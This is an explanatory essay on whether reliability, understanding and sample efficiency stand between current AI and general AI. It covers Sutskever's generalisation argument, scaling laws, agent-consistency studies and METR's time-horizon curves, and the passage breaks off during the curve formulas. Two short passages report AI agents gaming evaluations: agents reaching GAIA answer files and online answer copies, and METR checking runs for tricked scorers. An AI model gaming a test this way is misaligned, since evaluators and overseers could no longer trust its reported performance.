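# Reliability, understanding and sample efficiency as obstacles to general AI

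## What is the claim, and who makes it?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some executives say the industry has already built it. A number of researchers disagree. They argue that today's systems lack people's reliability, understanding and ability to learn from few examples, and that training the same kind of system with more data and computing power will not fix this, or will not do so soon. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gave the fullest recent statement of this view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

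Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs. This is different from its average success rate. For example, an assistant that books the right flight nine times in ten is hard to use if nobody can tell in advance which booking will go wrong. Understanding means grasping a concept well enough to use it and to apply it to unfamiliar cases, though some authors require more than that. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice.

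### How developers make a current model

Most current AI products have a large language model at their core. The model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of development, called pre-training, developers feed the network a very large body of text and have it predict each next fragment. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This task can teach the model about many subjects, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry.

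Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To get one that solves problems, developers add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. For example, the model might take thousands of steps to fix a bug in a program, and a grader then marks the result. The algorithm uses that one mark to make each of those steps more or less likely in future. In the plain version of RL, the model learns nothing until an attempt ends, so learning from long tasks is slow. Value functions, which estimate partway through how an attempt is going, would shorten the wait. RL also works best where somebody can check the result. Tests can show whether code works, but good judgement about which program to write is far harder to mark.

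After training, the developer normally freezes the model's weights. Whatever a user then supplies, such as instructions or documents, goes into the context window, a limited working memory for the current session. Models can pick up a task from this material alone, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three product codes rewritten in a new format will usually rewrite the fourth correctly. This learning doesn't change the weights, and the material is lost when the conversation ends. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) describes this limitation as a stagnation of knowledge. Unlike a person, who is changed by the first month in a job, the model starts the second month where it started the first, unless somebody saved notes and puts them back in the window.

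### Scaling, and what a scaling law predicts

Scaling means increasing the computing power, the data and the size of the model while leaving the method largely unchanged. Companies like it, Sutskever says, because it is a low-risk way to spend money: they know they will get something for it. That confidence comes from scaling laws. Researchers train a series of models of growing size, record the prediction error of each one (the "loss") and fit a curve through the points. Patel describes the curve for pre-training as a power law, which one can write roughly as

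$L(C) = L_{min} + k \, C^{-a}$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power (or the data, or the model size), $L_{min}$ is a floor that no amount of $C$ removes, and $k$ and $a$ are constants that come out of the fit. Suppose that $a$ is 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the removable part of the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.79. The gains keep coming, but each further cut of 11% costs ten times as much as the one before.

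A scaling law is fitted to past training runs and describes prediction error. Companies still use prediction error to gauge progress. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has shared how its pre-training perplexity, another measure of prediction error, improved over time, and proposed it as a yardstick for pacing AI development. But nobody has a formula for how much a given drop in prediction error improves reliability or understanding, so people who agree on the scaling curve can still disagree about whether scale will close the gaps.

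The meaning of "scaling" has also shifted. The leading laboratories now put a great deal of computing power into RL, for which Patel knew of no relationship as clean as the one for pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to RL and to models that reason at length before answering. Whether this supports scaling or the need for new ideas depends on which of the two RL on language models counts as. Sutskever concedes that the line is blurry, and that a different way to train models may be scaling or may just be a better use of the same computers.

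### What "general" means

The most cited definition of general AI is the economic one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote it as one of many definitions that, in their view, mainly suit the people who offer them. They add that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta admits he has no one-sentence definition. 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that Google DeepMind grades systems in five levels by performance and generality and tests ten separate cognitive abilities, while Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns.

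The last of these comparisons comes from 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay that finds four incompatible definitions of AGI in use. It also recounts a press briefing on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. When one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he answered that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission, even a spiritual notion. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also thinks AGI has arrived. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

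Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates them in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so he thinks AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness took nearly the opposite view, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would still learn and reason better.

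### The argument in premises

With those terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. Current systems fall well short of people in reliability, understanding and sample efficiency.
2. More scale, with the methods largely unchanged, will not close these gaps soon enough.
3. General AI requires closing them.
4. So general AI needs new ideas.

Measurements can test premise 1, but they go out of date quickly. Premise 2 is a forecast, and the argument depends mostly on it. Its "soon enough" doesn't specify a date, and people who seem to disagree about AI sometimes disagree only about that date. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 could still object that engineers might build a dependable system around an undependable model by checking its work, which is neither scaling nor much of a new idea in the sense the argument needs.

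Whether premise 3 is true depends on the definition of general AI. Under OpenAI's definition, a system must outperform people at most paid work. It surely has to be reliable to do that, because employers pay for work that they don't have to redo. It is less obvious that it has to be sample-efficient, because a system that had already practised every job for the equivalent of ten thousand years would meet the definition however slowly it had learned. On Chollet's view, the need for sample efficiency is close to true by definition. Agüera y Arcas can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion, since he thinks general AI has already arrived despite the gaps.

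The conclusion has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that current methods cannot reach general AI on any budget. The weak version is that they might, but new ideas would make it possible much sooner. Building general AI by scaling up current methods would refute the strong version, but failed attempts cannot prove it, because an optimist can always call for another tenfold increase in scale. Success through scaling would not refute the weak version, which compares what happened with what would have happened with new ideas. This makes the weak version easier to defend but much harder to test. Few people at the large laboratories would reject it outright, since those laboratories also employ researchers to look for better methods.

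### Earlier forms

The argument predates today's chatbots. Lake, Ullman and colleagues made it in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), when AI's impressive results were in object recognition, video games and board games. They argued that to learn like people, machines would need causal models of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and the ability to build new knowledge quickly from parts they already have. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized deep learning for, among other things, needing so much data and producing answers that are hard to trust fully.

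Critics have found similar gaps in very different generations of systems, which suggests that the gaps are fundamental. But those systems still became able to do many things while the gaps remained, so the gaps may matter less than the critics thought.

### Sutskever's argument from generalisation

Unlike earlier critics, Sutskever helped to build the technology he criticises. He co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In 2023 he told Patel that he did not expect language models to be an economic disappointment, but that if they were, he would guess the cause was poor reliability. By November 2025 he had a more general diagnosis.

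He starts from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests, yet their economic effect lags far behind their scores. He describes a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that the bug is there and fixes it, but introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first bug, and the two bugs can keep alternating.

Sutskever offers two possible explanations for why models score well on tests but make baffling mistakes. One, which he calls whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded. The other, which he discusses at greater length, combines the choice of training tasks with poor generalization. Researchers didn't have to choose data for pre-training because they used everything, but they do have to choose tasks for RL. Those who want good scores on release day take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the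 tests. This would do little harm if the skills models learned carried over to similar tasks, but Sutskever thinks they mostly don't.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expects the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations.

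Patel suggested to Sutskever that pre-training might just give a model its 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once, the way childhood or evolution prepares a person. Sutskever sees some similarity but doubts that pre-training is equivalent to either. He says a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make.

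Evolution is the more serious rival explanation, and he partly accepts it. Sight and movement mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years, so people may be born with most of what they need to see a road or pick up a cup. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He reasons that if people also learn these quickly and robustly, perhaps they "just have better machine learning, period". But the capacities people bring to programming, such as planning a sequence of actions or keeping track of objects, may be very old, so evolution could still explain part of the human advantage.

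Here Sutskever also ties sample efficiency to robustness. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each action, and the skill is remarkably robust. He takes both the fast learning and the robustness as signs of one ability, generalisation, which means performing well on cases unlike those seen in training. He says the most fundamental point is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The link is plausible, because a learner who draws the right lesson from a few examples doesn't need more, and that lesson still works when conditions change. If he is right, a single discovery could narrow the gaps in reliability, understanding and sample efficiency together. Otherwise each gap may need its own remedy, and scale might fix one but not the others.

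He does not expect scale to fix the underlying problem. He divides recent history roughly into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and he believes a new age of research is due because the data for pre-training is finite and computers are already large enough to try out most ideas. He says a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he does not believe it would transform everything. Current methods, in his view, will "go some distance and then peter out". They will keep improving but will not become the human-like learner he has in mind, which he thinks is 5 to 20 years away. He makes a weaker claim about value functions, that anything they make possible is also possible without them, only more slowly.

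He was speaking from unusual experience but gave no measurements, such as how often the bug returns or how the learning curves of people and models compare. He was also describing the systems of late 2025. His company's value depends on his being right.

The largest gap in the claim is that it does not identify a cause. Patel asked what people do that current training leaves out. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that not all machine-learning ideas can be discussed freely, and this was one he could not discuss freely. He did say that the ability must be achievable, since people have it, and that one obstacle might be that human neurons do more computing than researchers assume.

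In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and supplying hardware that would raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up", so he evidently objects to scaling the present recipe but not to scaling a better one. The announcement also described the research as closely guarded, so outsiders can check his observations about models but not his explanation of them. Investors have also backed other laboratories in search of technical breakthroughs. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 such companies founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Slightly more than half had published any code.

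## Do AI agents give the same result when a task is repeated or reworded?

Sutskever had no figures for how often his two bugs come back, but researchers have measured something similar in AI agents. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. It works inside a harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. When researchers give the same agent the same job several times, it often succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, which most published scores don't show.

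### What an average success rate hides

Agents are usually scored by their average success rate on a single attempt, or pass@1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) presents this score alongside two measures that need repeated attempts. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work where somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. When every attempt counts, as when eight customers make the same refund request, a suitable measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

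If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight attempts is practically certain to succeed (the probability is $1 - 0.1^8$), but the chance that all eight succeed is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too. Its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, whereas the owner of an agent that fails at random can't. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents the same score.

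Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the test's retail tasks but succeeded eight times in a row only 25% of the time. If every attempt had had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o did a fair share of the tasks reliably and did much worse than its average on the others. The simple power formula can also be wrong for a single task, because repeated runs often aren't independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out.

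Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer still mostly report single runs, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). The paper also criticizes pass^k because its average over tasks can stay flat while the agent gets steadier on some tasks and more erratic on others. It recommends comparing results on each task separately.

### Splitting reliability into parts

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from success. They are at Princeton, and they began with industries where failures kill people. In aviation, nuclear power and car-making they found four recurring concerns:

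- Consistency: does the system behave the same way under the same conditions? American aviation rules require flight-critical software to be deterministic.
- Robustness: does it cope when conditions change? Regulators have aircraft sensors tested at extreme temperatures and in turbulence.
- Predictability: can it tell when it is likely to fail? Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could go wrong.
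- Safety: how bad are the failures? Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Nobody can list in advance the conditions an agent will meet, so Rabanser and colleagues instead use measures that they call a working substitute.

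The most important measure for this section is outcome consistency. For each task, let $\hat{p}$ be the share of runs that succeed. The variance of the results is $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which is largest, at 1/4, when half the runs succeed. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the two:

$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{1/4} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 runs gets a consistency score of $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. With 4 successes it gets 0.36, and with 5 it gets 1. An agent that fails all 5 runs also gets 1, because its result never changes. By design, the measure doesn't reward success, which the accuracy score already captures. A high consistency score is therefore desirable only when accuracy is also high.

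Five runs is also a small sample, which tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent has exactly a one-half chance of succeeding at a task, its expected consistency score over five runs is 0.2 instead of 0.

### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right. The researchers also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

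They planned five runs of each task and set the model's temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. Results can still differ at zero because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load.

The researchers then tested the agents under changed conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also made each tool call fail with a 20% probability and changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, the researchers also asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

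### Small gains in reliability, large gains in accuracy

Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability rose only a little. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard, the 15 agents' average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of that contrast comes from how overall reliability is calculated. It is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and even the least accurate agent gets 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency. The overall score therefore starts near 0.7 for a nearly useless agent and has little room to rise. The separate measures are more informative, and they change unevenly between two OpenAI models. The figures for the airline tasks come from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

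| Airline tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but consistency barely changed. The figures seem to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because an accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts but no whole number of successes in 130. If so, GPT-5.2 gave the same result every time on 20 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 21.

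Agents are less consistent on GAIA. GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% of the questions correctly, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and its outcome consistency is 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Over five runs, a question scores 1 if the results all match, and either 0.04 or 0.36 if the agent is right on some runs and wrong on others. An average of 0.60 therefore means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. The four agents with higher accuracy all score 0.83 or 0.84, so they had mixed results on roughly a fifth of the questions.

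Agents vary in the steps they take as well as in their results. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests to agents that call software tools. These agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order (0.87 on a scale where 1 is identical) but filled in the details less consistently (0.69). For an airline agent, those details include which booking to cancel and how much to refund, so inconsistency in them can be serious.

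### What happens when the wording changes

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task disrupted AI agents more than tool failures did. Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to tool failures and changed data formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a lot. On GAIA, the agent with the best overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy when the questions were reworded, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy.

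Rewording did less damage on the airline tasks than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid moves, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same move. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

The fault test was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with rising odds of success. By that code, only about 2% of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$) end in an error that reaches the agent. The rewording test also has a flaw, because at least one rewording changes the question itself. One published example starts from a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.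 Two of its three reworded versions leave the agent to work out which city that is, but the other mentions Paris directly, which makes the task easier. If other rewordings changed the question in less helpful ways, some of the measured sensitivity would be a reasonable response to a different question.

### Does the agent know when it will fail?

An inconsistent agent would be much easier to use if it could warn people before its bad runs. There are two ways to test this. Calibration measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is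 no better than guessing.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it is right 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence on every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. In recent models, calibration has improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 is even consistently under-confident on GAIA. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but has stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA is right 79.2% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.57, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying its wrong answers.

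Safety has improved more clearly. The newest models break far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most remaining violations are mild. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations. However, GPT-5.5 complied slightly less often than GPT-5.2. The judge in all these cases was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Are larger models less consistent?

The case for new ideas would be weaker if scale made agents more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. They also cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, to show that a very capable system can still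 be unreliable.

There are other explanations for the pattern, though. Weak models fail often, and failing a task every time counts as consistency. The least accurate agent on GAIA gets 12.9% of the questions right and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate one. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, may matter too. Reasoning models ran at their default temperature because providers don't let users set it, while the other models ran at zero.

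*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each on diagnosing the root cause of a fault. It counted the cases a model solved only sometimes separately from those it never solved. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Sol's advantage was therefore mainly that it solved cases more consistently. With Luna, one method's accuracy was 62%, 69% and 76% on three identical runs, a large enough spread to reverse a comparison between two methods.

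So a stronger model can be far more consistent than a weaker one on one kind of work and about as consistent on another. That rules out a general law that larger models are more erratic. It doesn't show that scale made Sol better, since stronger and weaker models may differ in training as well as size.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Rabanser and colleagues are frank about the limits of their study. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They used one harness for each, and they accept that another harness could give quite different results. Twenty-six airline tasks is also a very small sample. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an agent's average score as

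$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2 + E[\sigma^2]}{M}$

where $M$ is the number of tasks, $\tau^2$ is how much the agent's true success rate varies from task to task, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from running each task only a few times. More runs shrink $\sigma^2$ and do nothing to $\tau^2$. For an agent with 80% accuracy on 26 tasks, the standard error could be as large as 8 percentage points even with unlimited repeats. A gap of 19 points between two models probably survives that, but small differences between neighbours on the leaderboard don't mean much.

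The overall score also depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. It weights its three parts equally and leaves out safety, because averaging safety in would hide rare disasters. A company that uses an agent to issue refunds might care almost only about consistency and safety, while one that uses it for brainstorming might prefer an agent whose output varies.

An earlier version of the study miscalculated outcome consistency. Its formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so 4 successes in 5 scored the same as 3 in 5. The correction can only raise scores, so the earlier version understated agents' consistency. The team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers. A folder they could open held a file with the correct answer, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to copies of the answers online.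 The team fixed all three problems for the final version. It says the general trend still holds with the newer models, and that on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor.

### Other repeated-run tests

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* covers 18 models on routine office tasks in realistic business software. The top model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five runs on 52% of the tasks. On its own, this measure, called pass^5, doesn't separate tasks a model can't do from tasks it can do only sometimes. Toloka is a data vendor reporting on its own benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that agents need more work.

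The same ambiguity affects the newest models. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are both more recent than anything in the Princeton study. The agent could set the inputs of a hidden circuit and read its outputs, and then had to submit a design that behaved identically in every hidden test. Each model had two runs at each of 18 circuits with no description of what the circuit did, and two more with a short one. Across all six models, only 12.0% of runs without the description and 14.8% of runs with it passed every test. Astra and Opus 5.5 had average scores of 0.48 and 0.45 on a scale where the hidden circuit itself gets 1, while the other four models scored less than 0.07. Most of the failures were probably due to difficulty rather than inconsistency, because no model ever passed every test on eight of the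 circuits. Even so, 16 submissions scored above 99% but failed at least one test, which would count as a failure in a chip.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Inconsistency should disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. An optimist about scale can therefore object that inconsistency needs no remedy of its own. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true in the limit but think it is of little practical use, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers will keep designing harder ones. Meanwhile, two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, because one fails on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can investigate and the other fails on different tasks each time.

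Higher accuracy does eventually force an agent to be consistent, but only when accuracy is quite close to 100%. If an agent's accuracy is $a$, its average outcome consistency must be at least $(2a-1)^2$, because the average of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of their average. This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, so the agent can still be erratic, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with 99% accuracy must also have a pass^8 of at least 92%, if its runs on each task are independent.

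The point about harder benchmarks is weaker. If benchmarks keep getting harder, there will always be some tasks on which models are erratic, but this is true of people as well. An employer needs a particular body of work done, and if models reach 99% on that work, they will be consistent at it however they score on newer tests.

A model could score 100% on a benchmark's own wording and still fail when a customer phrases the request differently. High accuracy shows that a model is robust only if the test covers the range of ways people will actually ask.

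The claim that people are more reliable than agents is less secure than it sounds, because it rests mostly on accuracy and everyday experience. The Princeton study gives a human accuracy figure for GAIA but no human consistency figure, which would be hard to get because people remember the question the second time.

Inconsistency also matters less when someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. Few companies would let an equally unpredictable agent issue refunds unattended. Longer tasks make the problem worse because the agent has more chances to go wrong before anyone checks.

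## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

The usual explanation for why AI agents fail at long tasks is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time, a 69-step job half the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, grades agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a similar reason for this measure, which is that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the single steps.

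The argument holds only if mistakes are permanent. A person who books the wrong hotel may notice when the confirmation arrives and book another. If agents also caught and fixed their mistakes, their success would fall more slowly as tasks grew longer. The rate of decline is therefore a clue to whether agents recover from mistakes. It also limits how much work employers can give an agent and still get the success rate they want.

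### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

METR starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. It pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The agent then attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and finds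 the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A time horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. An agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

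The best agent in the 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Both horizons had been doubling at almost exactly the same rate, about every seven months.

The human timings are the weakest part of the method. METR's testers start each task without prior context, as a new employee or freelancer would, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested how much such errors matter. If the timings were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore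 much more robust than any single horizon, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By May, however, the new suite also had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite has too few tasks longer than a day to measure where models start to fail on them.

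Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November, and also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. According to that report, the earlier pace was one doubling every four months, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

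Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton study of reliability, told the magazine that he was not surprised.

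These tests cover work that METR's older suite left out. A program could grade every task in that suite, and reinforcement learning suits such tasks. A time horizon measured there therefore probably overstates how far models can get on a job such as choosing a research direction. Designing a good evaluation is hard for people too, so how bad the result on evaluation design is depends on how often METR's researchers would call a human colleague's first attempt useful.

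### Three curves through the same data

METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but an employer may want 99%. Estimating a 99% horizon requires extending a curve beyond the range where the data are good, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve is used. Below, $t$ is the length of a task in human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $p(t)$ is its chance of success on a task of length $t$.

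The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it never changes, success decays with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time:

$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$

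The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the compounding-error argument in continuous form, since it treats a task as a long chain of small parts, any of which can end the attempt. The horizon for another success rate $q$ is

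$t_q = h \, \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$

On Ord's curve, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is about 1/70 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard would be constant. People, for example, face a high risk of death in infancy and then a long period of low risk. He reran METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which lets the hazard rise or fall:

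$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$

The shape parameter $k$ controls the change. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If $k$ is greater than 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If $k$ is less than 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got this far is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in. The horizon for success rate $q$ becomes

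$t_q = h \left(\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$

METR's own curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$

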